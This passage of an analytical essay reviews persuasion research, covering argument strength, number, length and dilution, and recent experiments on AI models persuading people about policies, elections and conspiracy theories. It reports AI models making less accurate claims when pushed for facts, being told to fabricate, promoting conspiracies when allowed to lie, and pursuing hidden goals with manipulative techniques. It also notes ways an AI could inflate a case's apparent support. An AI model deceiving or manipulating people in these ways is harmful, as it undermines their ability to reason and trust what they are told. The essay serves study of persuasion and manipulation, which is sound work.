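Something similar happens with formal logic, where it's clear which arguments are good. Hornikx and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. In one problem, the premises were that no healthy people are unhappy and that some astronauts are unhappy. It follows that some astronauts aren't healthy, but not that some healthy people aren't astronauts, although the second conclusion is easier to believe. When people had to answer quickly, they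 accepted believable conclusions that didn't follow more often than unbelievable ones that did.

People made fewer mistakes when they had unlimited time, but more time does not prevent every mistake. In experiments by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, people gave a quick answer and then reconsidered it. They seldom changed it, and they spent less time reconsidering when the first answer had felt right. A conclusion that someone already favors may easily feel right.

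It is sometimes reasonable to let prior beliefs influence one's judgment. Someone who knows from many studies that a treatment doesn't work should remain doubtful after reading one more study in which it appeared to work. But it is a mistake to consider the same kind of evidence good when it supports one's own side and poor when it supports the other.

To detect this, a researcher has to compare how people on each side respond to good and poor support. If supporters of a proposal accept a biased expert as readily as an impartial one, while opponents object only to the biased one, the supporters are applying the standard less strictly. But supporters' responses to the two experts may also differ less because their agreement is already near the top of the scale. Either way, if most participants already agree with the AI, an experiment could find that they respond little to evidence, even though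 they would respond to it on a subject they had no opinion about.

### What a rating of argument strength measures

Researchers often measure argument quality with the perceived argument strength scale, which Xiaoquan Zhao and colleagues published in 2011. It was meant to be less laborious than thought listing. The scale combines likelihood and desirability, although Fishbein, one of Zhao's coauthors, keeps them separate in his expectancy-value model.

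The scale has nine items. Readers rate, among other things, whether the reason in a message is believable, convincing and important to them, and whether they agree with it. They also rate whether the message would help their friends do what it recommends, such as quit smoking. Researchers then average the answers.

"Believable" is closest to likelihood, and "important to me" is closest to desirability. Agreement may reflect an opinion the reader already held, and "convincing" could reflect any of the three. The answers usually rise and fall together, which makes the scale statistically reliable but doesn't mean they all measure the same thing, because a reader who likes a message may rate it highly on every question.

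Hornikx and colleagues used eight of the items, all but the one about friends, to rate arguments that varied in both desirability and likelihood. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| | Better support | Poorer support |
|---|---|---|
| More desirable outcome | 4.47 | 3.96 |
| Less desirable outcome | 4.06 | 3.93 |

An argument with a less desirable outcome but better support scored 4.06, and one with a more desirable outcome but poorer support scored 3.96. A researcher who saw only a score of about 4 could not tell which premise was weak, or whether both were.

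Better support added 0.51 points when the outcome was more desirable but only 0.13 when it was less desirable, and this interaction was significant. The expectancy-value model predicts this pattern, which the slippery-slope experiment described earlier was apparently too small to detect. A test that paired good and poor evidence only with less desirable outcomes might therefore find that the quality of the evidence had almost no effect.

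Proposals whose arguments scored higher on the strength scale also received more agreement, with a correlation of .77. But changing the arguments raised the strength scores without significantly raising agreement, so most of this correlation probably comes from differences between the proposals. If people like the idea of more group workspaces at a university, they will tend to agree with the proposal and to rate an argument for it as strong.

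Researchers who study AI-written messages use similar measures. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* used a nine-item scale of "perceived message effectiveness", on which readers rated, for instance, how convincing a message was and whether it told them anything that mattered to them personally. A smoker who badly wants to quit could rate a message highly on both without looking at the evidence.

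## Number, length and specificity of arguments

The strong version of a text often contains more arguments than the weak version, or longer or more detailed ones. If an experimenter adds a survey to the strong version, the text gets longer, and the length may impress readers who never take in the survey, so that they seem to be responding to reasons. These features can also hide a real response to reasons, for instance when a writer pads the weak version to match the length of the strong one and the padding persuades readers.

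### Three arguments or nine

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo used the exam arguments to compare the effects of argument number and quality. Students read three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, and were told that the exam would begin either the next year or in ten years. One of the strong arguments was that adopting the exam would earn the university a national accrediting board's highest rating, and one of the weak ones compared examining only graduate students to racial discrimination.

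A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), adds that Petty and Cacioppo used a pilot study to make the strong and weak arguments about equally easy to understand. The students rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as "good" to "bad", and then listed their thoughts.

Students who thought the exam was ten years away favored it more after nine arguments than after three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Students who expected it the next year favored it more after nine strong arguments than after three strong ones, but less after nine weak arguments than after three weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that uninvolved readers go by the number of arguments, assuming that a proposal with many reasons behind it is probably good, while involved readers judge the quality of the arguments.

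If an experimenter compares nine strong arguments with three weak ones, both involved and uninvolved readers will prefer the strong version, but the uninvolved readers would have liked nine weak arguments just as much. If the experimenter compares three strong arguments with nine weak ones, the uninvolved readers will prefer the weak version. In a sample that includes both kinds of reader, the two preferences could cancel out, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that argument quality has no effect.

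Other evidence on counting is mixed. Tormala and Petty (2007) say it is well established that a larger amount of persuasive information persuades more, up to some limit, and call this "numerosity effect" pervasive. But Chaiken (1980) compared six arguments with two and found that the number affected involved readers but not uninvolved ones. The effect on involved readers fits the 1984 experiment if Chaiken's arguments were good, because those readers then had four more good reasons. The lack of effect on uninvolved readers does not fit, unless they were relying on some other cue, such as the speaker. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither number nor involvement had a significant overall effect.

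The 1984 experiment itself has hardly been repeated, according to *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a Radboud University project that Hornikx and Hoeken began in June 2026. They plan two exact replications, two approximate ones and a meta-analysis, and expect to finish in 2029.

Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related prediction, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that a large replication project failed to find this effect, that Luttrell, Petty and Xu then found it with a revised procedure, and that a further study with 1,219 participants in nine locations found it again. The effect in the last study was much smaller (f² = 0.025), explaining only about a fortieth as much of the variation in attitudes as the analysis left unexplained. If involvement works in a similar way, an experiment with 15 readers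 per version is very unlikely to detect its influence.

### When mild arguments join a strong one

So far, all the arguments in a message were equally good. Real persuaders often add minor benefits to a major one, and it isn't obvious whether this helps. In the expectancy-value model, readers add up what each argument contributes. They might instead take an average. Suppose that three arguments worth 0.6 each join the salary argument, which is worth 1.8:

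adding: 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.6
averaging: (1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.9

A student who adds the arguments' effects is now twice as favorable as after reading the salary argument alone, while a student who averages them is half as favorable. Psychologists have found both patterns when people judge other people or bundles of products. They call it dilution when mildly favorable information weakens the effect of very favorable information.

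*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments that tested for dilution. Each compared one strong argument alone with the same argument presented after three or four milder ones. The strong argument for a new railroad line, for example, was that passengers would save half an hour. The milder ones were that the route would have fewer curves and that the ride would be quieter and shake less. The table gives average attitudes and strength ratings, both on scales from 1 to 5.

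| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With milder arguments | Rated strength of the milder arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Rerouting a railroad line | 3.75 | 3.47 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Annual health check, weak additions | 3.56 | 3.11 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Annual health check, moderate additions | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.2 to 3.5 |

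Added arguments helped when people rated them above the middle of the scale and did harm when people mostly rated them below it. The health check experiment is the most informative because it tested both kinds with the same strong argument, that the check can detect heart disease early. Adding moderate arguments, such as tips on diet, raised support, while adding weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol and a break from one's daily routine, lowered it.

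The three drops are between about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, so a few weak additions can cause a drop as large as the usual difference between strong and weak arguments. The railroad result is less certain than the other two, because the researchers used one-tailed tests and a two-tailed test based on their published figures gives a p-value of about .09.

Obermaier and Koch interpret the gains as readers adding the arguments and the drops as averaging them. But readers could produce the same pattern by adding every time, if weak arguments count as negative. If each weak argument is worth −0.2, the total falls from 1.8 to 1.2. A weak argument could count as negative because people might suspect that a politician who mentions scratched tiles has run out of good reasons, even though few would think a quieter train is a bad thing.

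Readers could also always average the arguments together with their starting opinion. With a neutral starting opinion of 0, the salary argument alone gives (0 + 1.8) / 2 = 0.9. Adding three arguments worth 1.2 each raises the average to 5.4 / 5 = 1.08, while adding three worth 0.6 each instead lowers it to 3.6 / 5 = 0.72.

A group that reads no arguments would again be useful, to help tell whether readers average the arguments or count weak ones as negative. If readers average, weak arguments could persuade on their own and still dilute a strong one. If weak arguments count as negative, they would reduce persuasion with or without a strong one. Obermaier and Koch included groups that read only weak arguments in two of the experiments, but did not include a group that read no arguments.

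*Argument Integration and Attitude-Change* (Friedrich et al., 1996) varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments in a message about the exam, as well as participants' involvement. Adding weak arguments reduced attitude change, and the thoughts participants listed suggested that they were combining favorable and unfavorable reactions. This fits the first explanation, at least for the exam. The weak arguments for the exam are more likely to count against the proposal than a quieter train is.

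Dilution can hide an effect of argument quality. A message with one excellent reason and several trivial ones may persuade no better than a message with one middling reason, even if readers recognize which reason is excellent. Obermaier and Koch's arguments differed in how desirable the outcomes were, so their experiments don't show whether a badly supported argument also dilutes a well-supported one.

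### More words for the same reasons

A message with more arguments usually also has more words, and a reader who glances at it may notice only its length. Length could explain why uninvolved readers preferred nine arguments to three, but it can't explain why the longer text persuaded less in Obermaier and Koch's experiments.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, kept the number of arguments at three and varied only the number of words. They had 120 students read an interview with a biology graduate student who opposed preserving the environment. Each argument had about 160 words in the long version and 70 to 85 in the short one. The long version was wordier and more detailed but gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated the two as similar in strength.

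One or two weeks earlier, the researchers had asked the students to list facts they knew about preservation and things they had done for it. They divided the students into three groups by the length of these lists. The table gives average opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the message. The average before reading was 2.18.

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
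|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students who knew little, the long versions scored about 1.5 points higher than the short ones, and the long weak message scored highest. Among those who knew a lot, length made almost no difference, and strong messages scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones. The groups behind these averages had only 8 to 14 students each. The effect of length was significant only for students who knew little, but the difference between the effects for the two kinds of students was not significant (p < .17).

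Students with little knowledge rated the strong messages at about 10.5 for validity and the weak ones at 6.4, a gap about as large as in the other groups. But their opinions did not follow these ratings. Like Sorm's readers, they may have judged the arguments only when the researchers asked about them afterwards.

The experiment separates length from number well, but its strong and weak messages differ in both support and desirability. The strong arguments relied on sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones on people such as a friend's father who was on the board of a car company. Their claims also differed. One strong argument was that environmental rules increase unemployment, while a weak one was that they reduce what industrialists can earn. Another weak argument included the concession that burning more coal would pollute the air. Knowledgeable students may have rejected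 the weak messages because of the outcomes they described.

None of these studies varies the number of reasons while keeping the number of words constant. That would require comparing, say, a text with three reasons of 150 words each to one with nine reasons of 50 words each. But each of the nine reasons would have less room for evidence, so a researcher would have to choose reasons that need little explanation.

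### Spelling out the support

Extra words can also add support for a claim. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes O'Keefe's meta-analyses of experiments in which one version of a message stated its support more fully than another. In 13 studies, messages that named the sources of their information persuaded more than messages that didn't, with an average correlation of .07 (about 0.14 standard deviations). In 18 studies, messages that laid out their supporting arguments more completely also persuaded more, with an average correlation of .14 (about 0.28 standard deviations).

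The advantage of more complete arguments is large for this field, at nearly three quarters of the usual difference between strong and weak arguments. A persuader might have feared that more complete arguments would do worse, since every stated premise gives the audience something else to object to.

These results show that stating support helps, but not that people respond to the support itself. In a 1955 experiment by Cathcart, two speeches contained the same evidence, and one also named the person or document it came from, with the place and date. Listeners may have trusted the evidence more because they knew its origin, or they may have thought that a speaker who gives references knows the subject. If the second is true, an invented reference would work equally well. Most of the studies used good sources, and the few that tested poor ones gave inconsistent results.

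O'Keefe also found that more specific recommendations persuade more, with a correlation of .10 across 18 studies. In one study, some people received general advice about dental care and others received detailed instructions. Detailed instructions may persuade because they make the advice easier to follow, even though they add no evidence that brushing prevents decay. Making advice easier to follow had a large effect in the fear-appeal experiments when combined with a greater sense of risk. So an AI that gives more specific advice could become more persuasive without giving anyone a better reason to take it.

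### Detail as evidence, attraction and story

Detail about an outcome is harder to classify. For example, an argument might claim that the exam would raise starting salaries. The writer could add evidence that salaries rose by 8% at six universities that introduced such an exam. The writer could also add that the extra money would let graduates rent their own apartments, which makes the outcome more vivid and attractive but no more likely. Or the writer could say that salaries would rise because large employers would open recruitment offices on campus.

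Mentioning the recruitment offices makes the claim more specific, so more has to be true for it to hold. If the chance that salaries rise is 0.6, the chance that they rise because of new recruitment offices can't be more than 0.6, because salaries could also rise in other ways. But the longer story is easier to imagine, and readers may find it more likely.

Areni (2002), in *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, explains how this can happen. The model divides an argument into a claim, the data that support it and a rule that connects the two. An advertisement for a phone company, for instance, claimed greater savings on the grounds that the company was online and had low overheads. It left readers to supply the rule that companies with low overheads charge less. The probability of the claim is then:

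p(claim) = p(claim | data) × p(data) + p(claim | not data) × p(not data)

The vertical line means "given". The first term is the support from the argument, and the second covers the chance that the claim is true even if the data are false. If a reader gives both the data and the rule a probability of 0.8, the argument contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In what Areni calls a hierarchical argument, the claim of one argument serves as the data for the next. Adding another step with a probability of 0.8 lowers the contribution to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. In one of Areni's examples, an advertisement claims that a baby bottle has a vent that lets in air, which stops the teat from collapsing, which keeps the baby from swallowing air, which prevents colic. If the vent's presence and each of the four links have a probability of 0.8, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

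Areni predicts that readers won't multiply in this way, but will find each step plausible and accept the conclusion more strongly than their own beliefs justify. The predicted error grows with the number of steps. The prediction draws on work by Tversky and Kahneman, but Areni offers it as a hypothesis for future research and illustrates it with magazine advertisements.

An explanation can rightly make a claim more believable. The 0.51 is the probability that the whole chain holds, and the claim may be true for other reasons. Suppose a student puts the chance of higher salaries at 0.4 and then reads that the exam would make students learn more. The student gives this a probability of 0.8, and puts the chance of higher salaries at 0.8 if students do learn more and 0.1 if they don't. The student's estimate should then rise from 0.4 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

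The student may then realize that students would learn more only if two uncertain steps both worked out. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the chance of more learning falls to 0.64, and the student's estimate should fall to 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.55. That is still higher than 0.4, so the explanation was useful. But a student who finds the extra steps reassuring may end up at 0.8, and a researcher who sees only a rise from 0.4 can't tell how much of it was justified.

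Areni expects a similar error when a message gives several separate reasons. People tend to add up each reason's support and ignore the overlap. If two independent reasons would each establish a claim with a probability of 0.5, their combined probability of establishing it is 0.75, not 1, and it is lower if the reasons usually hold or fail together. An AI could therefore make an outcome seem more likely by presenting one consideration in several forms.

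Areni also predicts that arguments persuade better when they state rules that readers find plausible and leave implausible ones unstated. An advertisement for a drain cleaner, for example, mentioned that the product foams but did not claim that foam clears drains. This prediction is compatible with O'Keefe's finding that fuller arguments usually persuade more, because the experiments may mostly have spelled out plausible steps. An experimenter may therefore expose an argument's weakness by spelling out its worst step, or hide it by leaving that step unstated.

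Researchers count the factual claims in AI conversations, but a claim can be evidence, attractive detail or another step in a story. A higher count doesn't show which of these persuaded people.

### Controlling the confounds

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by keeping the other features constant, or by varying them separately from support and desirability.

| Feature that changes | What it can be mistaken for | How to control it |
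|---|---|---|
| More arguments | Better support or higher overall quality | Use the same number of reasons in every version, or vary number and quality separately |
| Weak arguments added to a strong one | Failure to respond to the strong argument | Keep the additions identical, and include groups that read the strong argument alone or no argument |
| More words | Better support | Match the word counts with neutral text, and check in a pretest that this text doesn't persuade |
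| Named sources | Better support, when the speaker merely seems well informed | Name a source in every version, and vary how relevant and impartial it is |
| More specific recommendation | Better support or a more desirable outcome | Word the recommendation identically in every version |
| More vivid description of the outcome | Greater likelihood | Describe the outcome in the same words, and ask about likelihood and desirability separately |
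| More steps in an explanation | Greater likelihood that the evidence justifies | Keep the number of steps constant, and vary how well the message supports each one |
| One reason in several forms | Several independent reasons | Have judges mark overlapping reasons before the experiment, and count each only once |

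## What AI persuasion experiments have varied

In AI persuasion experiments, the AI usually writes the arguments during the conversation, in reply to what the participant types. The researchers choose the model and its instructions, and sometimes limit the length or speed of its replies. Any of these choices can change the promised outcomes, the evidence and the number of claims at once.

The larger Nijmegen experiment varied desirability and support independently. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no 2025 or 2026 study that did the same with AI-written messages, though one may exist there or elsewhere. The evidence on AI therefore comes from comparisons that researchers made for other purposes.

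### Telling an AI to use facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 issues in areas such as healthcare and immigration. The AI then tried to persuade them of that position, and they rated their agreement again. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

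Participants got a random combination of model, training method and prompt, and some models also received information about the person they were talking to. The most basic of the eight prompts only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to present a lot of facts and evidence, and others told it to use strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values.

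The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The moral prompt did worse than the basic one. Of the eight prompts, the moral prompt comes closest to varying desirability, because it connects a policy to what the person already values. However, its result does not show that evidence persuades better than desirability. The moral prompt did not tell the AI to promise a better outcome, and the conversations it produced differed from those under the information prompt in almost every respect, including that the AI made fewer factual claims.

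To find out why facts helped, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in the persuaders' messages. It found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at .87.

Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was .76, but its 95% interval runs from .05 to .99 because there were so few prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion.

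The researchers then estimated the average number of claims for each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, and checked how well these averages predicted persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between combinations, and for 75% among models whose developers, rather than the researchers, had trained them for conversation. These percentages apply to differences in persuasion between versions of the AI, not between people who talked to the same version.

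### What a claim count includes

Suppose that an AI is arguing for a new bus lane. Each of these invented claims would add one to its count:

| Claim | What it adds to the case |
|---|---|
| A similar lane in a nearby city cut journeys by six minutes | Support for the claim that the lane would save time |
| Someone who takes 440 bus trips a year would save 44 hours | A more attractive outcome |
| A bus emits less carbon per passenger than a car | A separate argument |
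| The lane would be 3.2 meters wide | Specific detail, but no reason to want the lane |

An AI told to use many facts will probably make claims of all four kinds. Information density therefore combines support, desirability, the number of arguments and specificity, and usually length too. The gain of 0.30 points per claim is an average over whatever mix of claims the models produced.

The count also can't separate people who weigh each claim from people who are impressed by a long list, like the uninvolved students who preferred nine arguments to three.

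The analysis also has a statistical problem, because the researchers assigned prompts and models at random but not the number of claims. If a better model makes more claims and also chooses more relevant ones, the analysis attributes some of the effect of relevance to the number of claims.

Rating the style of a message does not measure how well its claims are supported. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an AI rate how far persuaders' messages relied on logic, emotion or authority. They found no clear link between logic and persuasion, either in 32 of their own conversations or in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. But the scale had only three levels, from "absent" to "dominant", so a message with one good statistic could get the same logic score as a message with ten bad ones.

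### More claims, but a smaller share of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. It gave 81% of the claims a score above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the most persuasive models were less accurate when they were given the information prompt, which was the most persuasive prompt. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

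Smithsonian Magazine quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as explaining that if you need a million facts, "you eventually are going to run out of good ...".

People still heard more true claims under the information prompt. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with it and fewer than 10 without it. At the accuracy rates above, that means at least 15 accurate claims instead of at most 8, and at least 9 inaccurate ones instead of about 2. (This is approximate, because the rates are averages over conversations of different lengths.)

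The AI's false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information, and it was not significantly more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The main Nijmegen experiment was weak for the same reason, since it barely changed the variable whose effect it was meant to measure.

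Accuracy differs from evidential support. An experiment that varied only accuracy would mostly test whether people can spot false claims, which is hard to do during a conversation, even with careful reasoning.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited the number of claims indirectly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models compete with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, on ten UK policy issues. The AI was more persuasive, even after the debaters had practiced against it. It also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

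The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's total effect fell from about 14 points to just under 10. If every claim contributed equally, the AI would have kept only about a third of its effect, but it kept about 70%.

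This comparison changed length and speed along with the number of claims. In a statistical analysis that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Speed is harder to rule out. The researchers mention that long, rapid replies may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, so the faster AI may have persuaded more because people reasoned less.

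Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. People could be responding to the content of the claims in the first two cases, but in the third they would be relying on a cue.

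Participants rated the strength of the slower AI's arguments about 12 points lower out of 100, and their enjoyment of the conversation about 6 points lower. But as with the perceived argument strength scale, a lower strength rating could mean that people found the promised outcomes less likely, less attractive or both.

Among people who took part again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The ELM predicts that attitudes last longer when people have weighed the arguments, so the AI's remaining effect might suggest that people had thought about what it told them. But they could have been thinking mainly about how good the promised outcomes sounded.

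Another of the team's experiments measured donations to the charity Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about how a donation produces measurable results, and compared it with professional fundraisers. People who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus. The AI's facts were purely arguments from consequences, but a fact such as how many children a pound would feed makes a donation seem both more certain to help and more worthwhile. The AI and the fundraisers differed in many other ways too.

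An AI can make an outcome sound more likely without giving any facts, by saying it will "definitely" happen. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically accounted for part of the advantage that Anthropic's Claude had over paid human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not explain their results this way, because their AI models used fewer such words than the humans did.

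### Voters who got no facts

Forbidding the AI to use evidence tests the effect of support more directly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in Canada and Poland before each country's 2025 election. Participants talked to an AI that favored one of two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

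The table gives the average gap in final ratings between people whose AI argued for one candidate and people whose AI argued for the other.

| Instructions to the AI | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, including to be fact-based | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| No facts or reasoning | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| No tailoring to the participant | Not tested | 8.4 |
| No guidance on how to persuade | Not tested | 8.1 |

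Without facts, the AI lost about 60% of its effect in Canada and almost 80% in Poland. The other two changes made no significant difference.

The same researchers had already run an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and another with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Neither included an AI that argued without facts. In the presidential experiment, they varied whether the AI talked about the candidates' policies or personalities, but told it to stick to facts in both cases.

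The Canadian and Polish results show that something in the factual replies mattered a great deal, but the no-facts instructions removed much more than evidence. The AI was usually instructed to highlight the candidate's achievements and the benefits of the candidate's policies, and to answer the participant's concerns. The no-facts version replaced all of this with instructions to keep things general and not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" or any other appeal to reason.

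In one of the published replies from Canada, the AI compares Mark Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a gardener who knows how to keep the economy healthy, but doesn't say what Carney would do. In a reply supporting Pierre Poilievre, the AI promises that people will "breathe easier" about money, which is desirable, but names no policy that would bring this about.

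Readers of replies without facts lose the evidence for a consequence, and often a clear idea of what the consequence is. In the expectancy-value model, this may lower both likelihood and desirability. Lin and colleagues compared the strategies used by the two versions of the AI and found that the no-facts version also did less to answer objections in advance and to prompt people to reflect.

The instructions in the last row of the Polish results also left out the request to highlight the benefits of a candidate's policies, but they didn't forbid facts, and the AI remained almost as persuasive as usual. The 5.9-point gap between this version and the no-facts version is larger than chance would easily produce (p ≈ .003, calculated from the published standard errors). So the ban on facts mattered, not just the missing request. This helps only a little, however, because an AI that can speak freely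 will probably mention benefits without being asked, while an AI that has to avoid specifics can't describe them very well.

The ban also left some factual claims in place. The accuracy analysis for Canada includes about 1,500 observations from the no-facts conversations, compared with about 3,000 from the usual ones, so a complete ban might have reduced persuasion further. The remaining claims in Canada were also less accurate on average than those in the usual conversations.

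In Poland, people who already supported Karol Nawrocki moved about 3 points toward his opponent after the no-facts AI argued for Nawrocki. Weak arguments for the university exam had also sometimes reduced support for it. Perhaps people who expected good reasons for their own choice were put off when the AI offered only metaphors.

### Beliefs without a promised outcome

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed in 2024 that talking to an AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, they removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, before and after talking to an AI that argued against it.

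In one version, the AI had to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, although it could still say that the theory was false. This was the only change that substantially reduced the effect. The AI worked about as well when the researchers told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade. It also remained effective when its replies were half as long, or when it sent a single message tailored to the person instead of having a conversation.

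These results rule out several explanations that the political experiments leave open. The AI didn't need to seem neutral or write at length. Small reductions in the effect could have gone unnoticed, though, because the researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a halving. Removing the evidence also meant, again, removing other things, especially direct answers to the reasons people had given and alternative explanations of the events.

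The experiments do avoid one complication. A conspiracy theory is a claim that something happened, and the AI doesn't ask anyone to support a policy or promise them anything. Its evidence can make the theory seem less likely, but there is no promised outcome for it to make more or less attractive. (People may still want a theory to be true, because it fits their view of the world or because their friends believe it.)

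For the same reason, the results don't apply directly to policies. Suppose that evidence raises a person's estimate of the probability that a bus lane would shorten journeys from 0.4 to 0.6. If researchers ask about that fact, the answer moves by 20 points out of 100. If they ask about the person's attitude toward the bus lane, the change depends on how much the person values shorter journeys. If the person rates that value at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, the argument's contribution rises by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points, about 3% of the scale's range. Evidence could therefore have a large effect on beliefs about facts and a small one on attitudes toward policies, even in people who reason the same way about both.

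Halving the length of the AI's replies did not noticeably weaken its case against conspiracy theories, but the AI that debated policy lost about 30% of its effect when its replies became slow and about four fifths shorter. Length may also matter more for policies, or the difference may simply reflect the larger cut.

### Evidence and the appearance of evidence

Costello et al. and Lin et al. compared evidence with no evidence, rather than good evidence with poor evidence. This comparison shows that people respond to evidence, but not that they can judge its quality. Someone who believes every statistic they read would also be persuaded more by an AI that uses statistics than by one that can't.

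Other experiments suggest that people often can't tell when an AI's evidence is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that models allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, depending on which side they argued. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than people who heard the case against it.

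When the researchers told a model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A false theory presumably has less true evidence behind it, so an honest AI has less to offer. If that is the reason, people were responding to how much support the AI seemed to give and had trouble recognizing when it was made up. An honest AI might also have hedged more or admitted evidence on the other side.

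Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found similar results for policies in the debaters' experiment. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

These people may still have been responding to reasons, since a false statistic about journey times is a reason to want a bus lane if you have no cause to doubt it. The studies don't show whether people would notice a flaw that is visible in the text, such as a survey of the wrong group or an expert in the wrong field. Sorm's readers noticed some flaws of this kind, but none of these AI experiments gave one group a relevant study and another group an irrelevant one for the same claim.

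### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind varied how manipulative the AI was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The participants considered questions about public policy, finance or health, and most discussed them with Gemini 3 Pro.

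Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Their distinction is close to the one a reason-responsiveness test is meant to draw, but it concerns what the AI does rather than why people change their minds.

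The experiment had three conditions, all of which gave people one-sided information. In the first, the researchers gave the AI a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the second, they gave it a hidden goal but no such techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third, people turned over information cards instead of talking to an AI.

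The researchers measured how often the AI used manipulative techniques and how much people's views changed on a scale from 0 to 100. They also let people act on their views, first by committing in principle and then by committing money. The AI changed both beliefs and behavior, by amounts that varied between subjects and countries. But using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful.

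That last result is a reason not to judge an AI's influence by its style. But it doesn't show whether people were weighing evidence, because the design doesn't separate attractive promises from supported ones. The researchers didn't control which outcomes the AI could promise or what evidence it could give. For example, a manipulative reply about an investment might exaggerate how much someone could earn, how likely they were to earn it, or both. The comparison with the cards has the same problem, and it also varies how people receive the information and whether they can ask questions.

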